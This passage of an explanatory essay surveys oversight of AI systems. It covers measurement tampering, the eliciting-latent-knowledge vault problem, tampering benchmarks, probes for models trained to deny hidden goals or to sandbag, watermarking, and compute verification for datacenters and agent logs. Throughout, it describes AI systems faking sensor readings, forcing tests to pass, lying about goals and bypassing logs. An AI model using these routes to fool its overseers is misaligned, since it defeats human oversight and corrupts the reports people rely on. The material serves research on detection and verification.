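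An agent's reports stay useful only if it is not penalized for admitting problems. If developers train a model to stop making admissions, they may reduce the admissions without reducing the faults, as happened at Google. They can instead fix the fault an admission reveals, or improve the test that failed to catch it, and leave the admission itself out of the model's grade.

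## When the AI can influence its own sensors

A developer who runs the tests before reading the agent's summary still has to trust the tests, and an agent with access to the code may be able to change them. Physical sensors have the same weakness. Suppose the robot sent to close the water valve leaves it open and diverts the water into a narrow drain hose just before the flow meter. The meter correctly reads zero, and the narrow hose raises the pressure near the pump. An overseer would conclude from these readings that the pipe is blocked, even though the water is still running.

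Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system causes sensors to show a good outcome that did not happen. It differs from other causes of a false report in where the error enters and what would reveal it.

| What went wrong | Where the error enters | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The flow meter jams at zero | The sensor | A second meter of a different make |
| Someone alters the reading on its way to the overseer | The transmission | A digital signature |
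| The robot reports "valve closed" when the valve is open | The self-report | The flow meter |
| The robot diverts the water before it reaches the meter | The scene being measured | A sensor on the water's new path |

Signing the meter's data would not reveal the diversion, just as signing a camera's images would not reveal that someone had hung a photograph in front of the lens. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues give the example of an attacker who warms a temperature sensor. The sensor still encrypts and authenticates its readings, but the readings are wrong. An overseer cannot keep the robot away from what the sensors measure, because the robot has to work there.

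An AI can tamper with its measurements without intending to deceive anyone. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model trained to write code that passes tests may force the tests to pass instead. Training that rewards good readings also rewards tampering that produces them, so the model may learn to tamper wherever that is easier than doing the job.

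### The guarded vault

An AI that tampers with a camera may have the information that would expose the tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train the AI to report that information. Its example is an AI that operates a building's locks and machinery to protect a diamond while the owner watches through a camera.

The AI uses a predictor, a model that takes the recent video and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for plans whose predicted video would look good to a human, and many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake would look as good on camera as one that stops the thief.

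The predictor must represent a thief's tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond afterward. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They propose adding a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

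Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

| Case | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
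|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the lens | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its errors on the labelled cases. Neither the honest reporter nor the human simulator makes errors on these cases, so training does not favour the honest one, and more cases of the same kind would not change this. Adding the perfect fake would make matters worse, because people would label it "yes". Mistakes like this favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

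### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues tested each method by trying to imagine a case in which it would fail. They rejected it if they found a plausible counterexample, even an unlikely one, because they wanted a method that would still work for AI far more capable than people.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first proposes improving the labels. A trusted person could plan a trick, carry it out and label the result, which would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough viewer could pass this test by checking for every trick a human might devise. If people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, it would look for all 100. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

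AI assistants could teach people such facts, enabling them to label harder cases. But training a network may take much less computing power than discovering the same patterns through research that people can follow, so assistants able to explain everything the vault's AI had learned might need far more computing power than the AI itself. People might instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts the video best, but that model might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond. They could then predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was there.

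The other approach was to penalise features that a dishonest reporter is likely to have. Training would then minimise

error on the labelled cases + penalty.

Since both reporters have the same error, the penalty decides between them.

A penalty on complexity might favor the translator, which needs only the meaning of a few concepts, over the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But translation gets more complicated as the predictor gets larger and stranger, and eventually simulating a human becomes simpler. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, although the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less convincing than the earlier ones. Training cases that require enough difficult reasoning might make simulation too slow.

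"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished predicting the video. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. But a thief might disable the camera first and steal only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then establish that the owner will believe the diamond is safe before it establishes whether the theft happens. A reporter that answers "yes" at that point, when asked whether the diamond is safe, is faster than the honest one.

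Another penalty would apply to reporters that work with many predictors, because a translator fits only one, while a simulator needs only the video and so can work with many. A simulator could avoid this penalty by memorising its own predictor and producing nonsense with any other. The last proposal was to compare answers across similar cases. If two plans are almost identical and the reporter mentions tampering only where a person could see it, something is wrong. But training might then produce a reporter whose answers pass every consistency check people can apply and are still untrue.

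Ordinary training might not produce a human simulator. Some researchers expect a reporter trained on easy questions to answer hard ones honestly, though the counterexamples show that this isn't guaranteed. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Experiments with staged measurements

Roger and colleagues turned the vault into an experiment by generating short programs in which a "vault" is a list containing an object called Diamond, and a protector and a robber each run some code. Each program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness in the vault, and checks whether a printout of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector overwrites the functions that report shine and print the contents. The robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three measurements are positive even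 though the diamond is gone.

The 5,000 programs in the trusted data use only simple actions, so the measurements always match the truth. The 20,000 in the untrusted data also use harder actions, and in 10% of them every measurement is positive although the diamond is missing. A detection method may use all the measurements, but it gets no labels showing whether the diamond is actually there in the untrusted data. This setup represents an overseer who understands an AI's early behaviour but not what it does after further training.

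The scores are AUROCs, which were also used for the AI judges of customer-service conversations. Here they measure how well a method distinguishes genuine successes from fake ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printout | Three methods scored 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89 |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | An auditor's checks of the bank's website, a phone call and transactions | The best method beat simple baselines but was far from perfect |
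| Text altered under certain conditions | Whether the altered text has three properties | The best method did notably better than the baselines |
| Computer programs | Whether each test passes | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The method that scored 0.93 uses examples of failed tampering. For instance, if an AI hacks only one of two cameras, one picture shows a diamond and the other doesn't. The method trains a classifier to recognise such contradictions from a model's internal calculations, then applies it to cases where all the measurements agree. The method that scored 0.91 looks for cases unlike the trusted ones, and the one that scored 0.89 leaves some of the untrusted cases out of part of the training.

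The contradiction method failed on a version of the stories that explicitly said whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues think the classifier learned to predict what the auditor would notice rather than whether tampering had occurred, which would make it very close to the human simulator.

These were small models, and the researchers had written the tampering into the data themselves. No AI was trying to avoid detection.

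### Reading a model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Researchers train the weights and the constant b on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and the probe raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A probe takes far less compute to run than a second AI that reads everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google had added probes to Gemini in production by January 2026.

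Recent tests have mostly looked for lies and sabotage. They are relevant to tampering because an AI that has knowingly faked a reading must deny it or leave it out to hide it when an overseer asks.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One learned to assume its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating her sentences into French, but said it had no information about her gender when asked. The researchers scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

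| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the trained models' chains of thought scored 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing, partly because the researchers had kept only answers whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. They also rechecked an earlier probe said to catch at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. After they corrected how its threshold was set, it caught 73.2%.

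Four months later, larger probes did much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, using activations from several layers of the model and many points in the text. In two sabotage tests, they gave agents an ordinary task and a secret one that the user had not requested. After each step, they inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything like this, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on the two tests, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best AI monitors that read only the agents' actions.

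The same study tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Two models could give the same denial of the same goal, one honestly and the other falsely, so nobody could tell from the text which denial was false. For five of the eight models, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997, which a probe that only simulated a human reader could not have done. But the probe was trained on falsehoods that people could recognise from the context, so it remains unclear whether it would detect tampering that no human could understand.

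The big probe may also be unnecessary for some of this work. Across the eight models, comparing each model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to a question about its honesty gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

A probe can be only as accurate as the model's belief. The lowest score, 0.63, was for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues found signs that the model did not always believe it had this goal, and the score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Another model steered business customers towards a fictional computing company but behaved normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. An overseer who tests a model in the wrong setting could therefore clear it by mistake.

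False alarms are a further obstacle. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases when researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when they allowed 1%. If an agent took 10,000 honest turns and falsified ten jobs, an overseer using the 2% rate would get about 200 false alarms and catch about six of the falsified jobs. At the 1% rate, the overseer would get about 100 false alarms and catch about two.

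These results don't show what would happen if developers trained a model to avoid setting off the probe. It might learn to be honest or to hide the pattern the probe detects, much as the model in Google's accidental experiment stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

### A secret signal in the controls

Engineers who run industrial plants can test whether sensor readings are live. The test was designed to detect replay attacks, in which an intruder records normal readings and plays them back while interfering with the plant. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to burglars replaying a security video. Saboteurs have damaged machinery in real plants this way.

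Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking, which adds a small, secret random signal to the plant's controls. If the readings are genuine, the signal's effect will appear in them.

Suppose a controller randomly turns a heater slightly up or down every minute. Let w be +1 for up and −1 for down, and let y be the difference between the temperature reading and what the controller would have expected without the signal. If the heater acts quickly, then

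y = bw + n,

where b is the size of the signal's effect and n is random noise. The overseer multiplies each y by that minute's w and averages the results. Because w² = 1, the average will be close to b if the readings are live. Recorded readings contain the effect of an old signal, which has no connection with the new one, so their average will be close to zero.

If b is 0.1 degrees and the noise is typically 0.5 degrees, the average of 400 readings has a typical error of 0.5/√400, or 0.025 degrees. An alarm set at 0.05 would miss a replay about 2% of the time and go off falsely about as often. Doubling the signal would give the same reliability with 100 readings, but it would disturb the plant more. In one simulation by Weerakkody and colleagues, a watermark that revealed replays of water-level readings also worsened control performance by 30%. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*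 (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to balance detection against performance when engineers do not know the plant's exact behaviour in advance.

The method fails if the attacker knows the secret signal, and an AI that ran the heater would know it. A separate device would have to add the signal after the AI issues its commands. Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a design in which the actuator adds the signal and the sensor has no access to it.

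The simple average also misses false readings that still follow the controls. For example, adding five degrees to every live measurement leaves the watermark in place. Other statistical tests can catch many such distortions, but an attacker who knows how the plant works and can also interfere with its inputs may be able to defeat them. Weerakkody and colleagues therefore suggest adding extra components whose behaviour changes according to a secret sequence. In their simulation, this exposed an attacker who knew everything except the sequence, but did not expose one who knew the sequence too.

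Watermarking is less useful against a staged scene. If the overseer randomly varies the pump's speed, the pressure will change with it whether the valve is closed or water is flowing through the robot's drain hose. The test shows that the sensor is connected to a working plant, but not that the plant is in the right state.

### Sensors out of reach

A simpler remedy is to install sensors that the AI cannot reach and does not know about. A moisture detector in the drain would reveal the diverted water without anyone interpreting the robot's activations. Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that defeats every sensor. People would also have to keep adding sensors to protect themselves from their own system.

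Hidden sensors can also become less useful as developers use them. If developers penalise the robot in training whenever the moisture detector goes off, the robot may learn to send the water somewhere else without learning that the detector exists. Developers can avoid this by keeping some sensors out of training and using them only to check the result. Even then, each correction they make in response to a hidden sensor reveals a little about what that sensor measures.

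A capable system might also change the scene so much that every sensor gives a correct but misleading reading. A good enough fake diamond would look right on camera and pass weight and hardness tests. But each additional property measured makes the fake harder to produce. To get the right readings from sensors in the pipe, in the drain and on the floor below, the robot would eventually have to stop the water, and closing the valve would be easier. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant and could pretend to generate electricity by buying it elsewhere or hacking the meters. Either trick would be much harder if the overseer also measured the plant's fuel use and the heat in its cooling water.

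This reply applies only to results that instruments can measure soon after the event. Roger and colleagues doubt that overseers could judge an AI's alignment research this way, because people may not recognise good work until someone has solved the whole problem. An AI could do poor research for years without tampering with anything.

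## Checking what an automated datacenter has computed

Instruments are little better at identifying a datacenter's work than at judging its quality. A power meter shows how hard the machines are running, but chips do the same kind of arithmetic whether they are training a permitted AI model or a forbidden one. A permitted model also puts the same load on the chips whether it is writing emails for a fraudster or for anyone else. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. Programs that also use data on network traffic and chip activity have recognised training with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work.

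The operator's records would show whether the datacenter's computations broke a rule, but they also contain customers' private messages and the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that a rival would most like to steal. An overseer from a rival state therefore has to check for violations without finding out anything else from the records.

### One request, from cable to verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes adding equipment to existing datacenters to check what they have computed, under an agreement between rival states. The states might agree, for example, to run only approved models and never to use them for fraud. The design aims to catch the violation that is hardest to detect, the use of an approved model for a banned purpose. It is a draft and exists only on paper.

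Suppose a customer sends a question to one of the operator's models. The question enters a group of a few hundred chips whose only outside connection is a monitored cable. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, cuts the stream into pieces and computes a hash of each one. The tap does not need to detect where a question begins or ends, and it has no software for an attacker to reprogram.

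The overseer receives hashes of the data as commitments. If the data is changed later, it will no longer match them, so the operator cannot alter the record undetected after learning which parts the overseer wants to check. If each 32-byte hash covers a megabyte, a cable carrying a gigabyte a second produces only 32 kilobytes of hashes a second, and nobody can reconstruct the data from them.

The operator needs to check that the overseer's tap isn't hiding secrets in what it sends. A fibre splitter, which is just strands of glass fused together, gives the operator a copy of the outgoing hashes, and the operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic. The tap sends no time stamps, because their last digits could carry a message, so both sides record when each hash arrives. Slight variations in the light could also carry a message, so one of the operator's devices reads the signal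 and retransmits it. Another splitter lets the overseer confirm that this device has not changed the hashes.

The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a manifest listing which hashes cover which question or file. Later, the overseer picks intervals at random and asks to check them. The request travels over a one-way link, so nothing can leak back along it.

The operator then feeds the matching data into an evaluation environment, a small cluster inside its own building with no outside network connection. No confidential data leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The cluster has at least three computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the operator, one by the overseer and one by a third party. Each computer recomputes the hashes, and the operator fails the check if any data is missing or does not match.

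Next, each computer reruns the question on the declared model, which exposes an operator who claims to have used an approved model but used another. Fast AI chips are too complicated to trust, so a simpler device gives them the question without the recorded answer, then compares the two answers itself. This prevents a sabotaged chip from faking a match by copying the recorded answer. Other programs, including AI inspectors, look for banned uses.

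Finally, the computers compare their verdicts, and no message leaves unless they agree. This stops the overseer's computer from sending out secrets and the operator's from hiding a violation. If all is well, the message may repeat the hashes that the overseer asked about. Otherwise it can point to the suspicious ones. A disagreement starts an investigation. Someone could still leak one bit by causing a fault on purpose, so the two sides agree beforehand on how many faults they will tolerate.

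### What people still have to guard

All of this depends on the tapped cable being the only way for data to leave the datacenter. An employee could carry results out on a hard drive, or a hidden radio transmitter could send them. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, everyone who enters, every device they touch, the tap's cabling, and any radio signals or sound from the servers. Inspectors also examine random samples of the splitters, one-way links and sensors.

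Seals help, but the author doesn't expect them to be enough against a highly capable state in the near future. Inspecting the chips isn't enough either, because researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon in a way that is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

The draft's goal is to keep hidden channels below kilobits a second, which is much easier than eliminating them. A channel of one kilobit a second could carry about 11 megabytes a day, roughly the text of 20 novels. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 250 years. The limit therefore protects much better against the theft of a model than against someone smuggling out a few forbidden answers.

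The author thinks the system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For $1 billion of hardware, that means less than $100 million, and ideally less than $10 million. These are targets for what governments and companies might accept, not estimates of what the equipment will cost.

Rerunning a request also has to give exactly the same answer. AI chips round off intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The operator therefore has to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip handled at once. One commenter on the draft called reproducibility across a whole fleet a "re-engineering nightmare". The author replied that common software for answering requests already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this but still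 thought training would be much harder to recheck. The author, too, suggests checking requests first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

False alarms are also a problem. If the AI inspectors wrongly flag 1% of 10,000 daily checks, they raise 100 false alarms a day, and a guilty operator can hope that a correct flag will be mistaken for one of them.

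The draft's second plan would not need the evaluation environment. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show mathematically that a particular computation gave a particular result without revealing the private data used in it. For a model with 13 billion weights, one proof takes about 13 minutes on a single chip. According to the draft, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the overseer could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the work differed from the operator's account. But nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce the chips' exact rounding inside such a proof.

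### Other ways to get evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the overseer must check both that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden datacenters. The tap design covers only known datacenters. When a commenter objected that a state could build others in secret, the design's author agreed and called the problem out of scope.

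Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, any of which might reveal a datacenter that has no taps. The layers tend to fail for different reasons. For example, a flaw in a chip does not make an engineer less likely to talk, though some states may frighten their engineers into silence.

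One on-chip method is remote attestation, in which each chip holds a private key. The overseer sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with hashes of the software it has loaded. A valid signature shows that a chip with that key loaded that software, but not what data the software then processed. A thief who extracts the key can sign anything, and the overseer also has to trust the manufacturer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing chips might not be secure enough against attacks by states.

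A chip could also count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but they are for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheater because firmware can access them.

Remote video can show whether the chips are where they should be, but even a perfect video would not show what they are computing. Avellar and Grunewald worry that an operator could replace the live video with an AI-generated one. They suggest that the auditor control the encrypted connection and give staff unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. Each fixed camera should sign its pictures and be in view of another camera.

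Response times can reveal roughly where a chip is. Light travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip has to sign the reply, or another machine near the server could send it instead. An operator can still make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies.

The table gives the authors' own views of readiness.

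| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which software the chips ran | Probably possible to evade without substantial further research | Baker and colleagues |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Probably possible to evade without substantial further research | Baker and colleagues |
| Power and similar sensors | Whether the declared work adds up | Probably possible to evade without substantial further research | Baker and colleagues |
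| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Needs little preparation, but effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| On-chip counting | How many operations a chip performed | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to deploy widely | Ansari |
| Remote video | Which chips are at a site | About a year, with medium effectiveness | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Response times | Roughly where a chip is | About a year, with high effectiveness | Avellar and Grunewald |

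The methods closest to use mostly locate chips, and those that could reveal what the chips compute need more work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, although inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that verifying compliance with datacenter rules appeared possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Ansari estimates that on-chip counting will take a total of five and a half to eight years, which from April 2026 means late 2031 at the earliest.

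### A computing account

An overseer can also add up a datacenter's work, much as a nuclear inspector calculates a material balance. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of this speed, a figure known as their utilisation. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

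If the operator declares 8 × 10²⁴, then about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 23% of the calculated total, are unexplained. The gap could matter legally because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. If all the work went into one model, the calculated total exceeds this threshold but the declared total does not.

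But the 40% utilisation figure is an assumption. At 30%, the chips would have performed only 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the declared work would account for all of them. Each percentage point of utilisation corresponds to about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, so an overseer who wants to rule out a hidden job of 10²⁴ operations has to know the utilisation to within about four points. Baker and colleagues list two related problems that still need research: estimating utilisation and estimating the power use expected at that level.

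A dishonest operator could run the declared work at full speed, report that it ran slowly, and use the time saved for something else. Rerunning a sample on the same type of chip would show how fast the work can run, but not how fast it originally ran.

Scher and Thiergart describe accounting for a datacenter's computation in chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the overseer can verify how the site used 90% of them, 720,000 remain unverified, equivalent to 1,000 chips running all month. At 40% utilisation, these could provide about 10²⁴ operations, and the overseer has to judge whether that is enough to break the agreement. The method depends on knowing that a chip did nothing else during its verified hours.

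Overseers can test whether a machine has room for hidden work by filling its memory with random data and requesting pieces of it without warning. Memory in the same server can respond in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. A machine that has moved the random data elsewhere to make room should therefore respond late. Nobody has yet demonstrated this test over a datacenter network, and filling the memory of a group of chips would interrupt their work for tens of minutes.

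Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. The groups could still be used to answer customers' questions, but combining them for a large training run would be impractical. The overseer would then have less need for an exact account of what the chips computed.

### A datacenter under the sea

The undersea datacenter off Shanghai was operating by May 2026, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts ‘World’s First’ Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center* gives its capacity as 2,000 servers and 24 megawatts. That is 12 kilowatts per server, about what a server with eight AI chips needs. If every server had eight AI chips, the site would hold 16,000, more than in the example above. The real number is probably lower, but El.kz's *China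 activates world’s first offshore wind-powered underwater data center* reports that China Telecom has installed clusters of graphics processors there.

Some of the guarding would be easier underwater than on land, since no employee can walk out with a hard drive. The overseer's staff could count the chips on shore and watch the crew seal each module. Once a module is underwater, though, nobody can examine its seals or remove a splitter for testing without raising the module. This is possible, since Microsoft once raised servers that it had sunk off Scotland. Clubic's *Data center sous-marin* (2026) reports that those servers failed an eighth as often as servers on land, which suggests that a module could stay sealed for a long time between inspections.

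The overseer would have to choose where to put the taps. A tap on shore is easy to inspect, but it could miss traffic on a second cable to the modules or on a splice into the first. Republic World's *China Switches On World's First Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre for AI Workloads* puts the site about 10 kilometres from the coast and about 10 metres deep. An earlier report gave the depth as about 35 metres, but divers can work at either depth. A tap inside each module would catch traffic on a spliced cable, but nobody could easily check that the tap itself was intact. Using both and comparing their hashes would make a splice harder to hide.

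The shore station could also house the evaluation environment. The requested data would then leave the sealed modules but stay on the operator's premises if the operator ran the station.

### A datacenter in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million datacenter satellites (Digital Journal, 2026, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The plan, called Starmind, may never reach that scale. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, notes that the licence's first deadline is 2033 and expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and chip life. Canales used to work for Viasat, which had petitioned in the case.

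Other companies are also preparing. *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Google has booked a rocket for its own satellites. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Nvidia has redesigned its Vera Rubin computing platform for space. A few small systems are already in orbit. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Forethought, 2026) lists among them a satellite with one H100 chip and 12 Chinese satellites that have run an Alibaba language model.

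An overseer would have to install everything before launch, because afterwards nobody could open a satellite or replace a failed tap. Satellites can send data to the ground by radio and to each other by laser, so the overseer would have to tap every transmitter, rather than a single cable, and be sure that the satellite had no others. Three mutually distrustful computers would add weight to each satellite. The alternative, sending sampled data to an evaluation environment on the ground, would break the draft's rule that confidential data stay inside the monitored facility.

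Orbit has some advantages for an overseer. Forethought expects it to remove almost all threats from insiders and physical access, leaving ground stations and the pre-launch supply chain as the weak points. Slow links between satellites will probably restrict them to answering requests at first, much as the limits Scher and Thiergart propose would restrict groups of chips on Earth. A satellite's power is also limited by its solar panels, so an overseer could estimate its maximum computing capacity by measuring the panels from the ground or from one of the inspection craft that several countries are developing.

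Broken chips would make it harder to account for all the computing. Forethought assumes that about 9% of computing capacity will fail each year and that nobody will repair it. In the 10,000-chip example, an operator could report 900 working chips as dead and secretly use them for 9.3 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. Remote attestation would not expose this, because a hidden chip would not respond, just like a dead one. Careful measurements of the satellite's heat might reveal that the chips were still running.

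JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) argues that the law has not caught up with satellites that serve as data centers. But Leicht argues in *Escape Velocity* that American law still applies to satellites launched from the United States, though a government has few practical ways to intervene once they are in orbit. He wants remote oversight and an off switch in place before launch, perhaps one that shuts a satellite down if it loses contact with the ground. That would help a government stop a satellite, but it would still need evidence of what the satellite was computing.

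*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) proposes checking an AI's decisions in real time on board small satellites. It points out that an orbital datacenter may run on its own for 86 minutes of each orbit. Such checks could help an operator control its own satellite, but an outside overseer would also need proof that the operator had not changed the checks.

### Logs for a single agent

A company that wants to check one AI agent can use the same kind of commitment on a smaller scale. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters the third entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the fourth. They could recalculate all the later hashes, so the overseer collects the latest hash regularly, for example every hour. Once the overseer has the noon hash, nobody can change, remove or insert an earlier entry without causing a mismatch, however long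 the log is.

If the agent writes its own log, the overseer has only the agent's account of what it did. It is better to send all the agent's commands through a separate program that records each command and the reply. This program serves the same purpose as the network tap and can also be bypassed. An agent that can run its own code may find another way to reach the internet, and the log will not include what it does there.

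Consider again the agent that requests a refund and gets the reply "accepted", although the payment fails overnight.

| Claim | What an intact log from a separate program shows |
|---|---|
| The agent requested the refund at 10:02 | Strong evidence that it did |
| The payment system replied "accepted" | Strong evidence, especially if the payment system signed its reply |
| The agent made no other payment | Evidence only if the agent had no other route to the payment system |
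| The customer received the money | Not established |
| The customer was entitled to the refund | Not established |

The log does show which payment to look for in the customer's bank record.

Logs can be as confidential as a datacenter's traffic. *A system overview* describes a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A hospital could use it to let an outsider ask whether an agent had opened any patient's file without permission. The protocol's designers acknowledge that a hidden instruction in the files might mislead the auditor.

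Another commenter on the datacenter draft pointed out that its two adversaries are both groups of people. An honest operator might run a model that does harm through channels the model has permission to use. The record would be accurate, so the hashes would match and rerunning the request would reproduce the same answer. Only the step that examines the content could reveal the problem, and only if the inspector recognised the harm.

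## Whether nuclear verification carries over to AI agents

The datacenter designs borrow a good deal from nuclear safeguards. Hashes from a network tap do much the same work as a sealed camera's signed pictures, and a count of chip-hours resembles a material balance. Some people want to borrow the institution too, and set up an "IAEA for AI" that would inspect AI developers as the agency inspects nuclear plants. The case for borrowing depends on five premises about why nuclear inspectors can trust evidence from places they seldom visit:

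1. The thing they control leaves traces that are hard to erase.
2. An agreement binds whoever makes the declaration, and someone can penalise a false one.
3. The overseer owns its instruments, or can authenticate their data.
4. Detection comes before the harm.
5. When remote evidence fails, the overseer can send someone.

If all five are also true of AI, nuclear methods should work for it. If only some are, some of the methods may still be worth having. Without lasting traces, for example, swipe samples would be useless, but seals would work just as well.

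Whether nuclear verification carries over also depends on who is under suspicion. A state might hide a training run from a rival, a company might hide a dangerous fault from a regulator, and an AI agent might hide what it did from the company that runs it. The IAEA has long experience with states and plant operators, but no experience with equipment that has its own aims.

### A good record, with few tests

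*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) presents the most detailed optimistic case. It examines nonproliferation treaties, American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most notably the IAEA's older inspections, which concentrated on declared sites and missed secret ones such as Iraq's.

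The strongest verification systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation, but they faced at most a few. A system that caught three violations out of three could have a true detection rate as low as 37%, because at that rate it would still catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The record also leaves out any violations that were never discovered.

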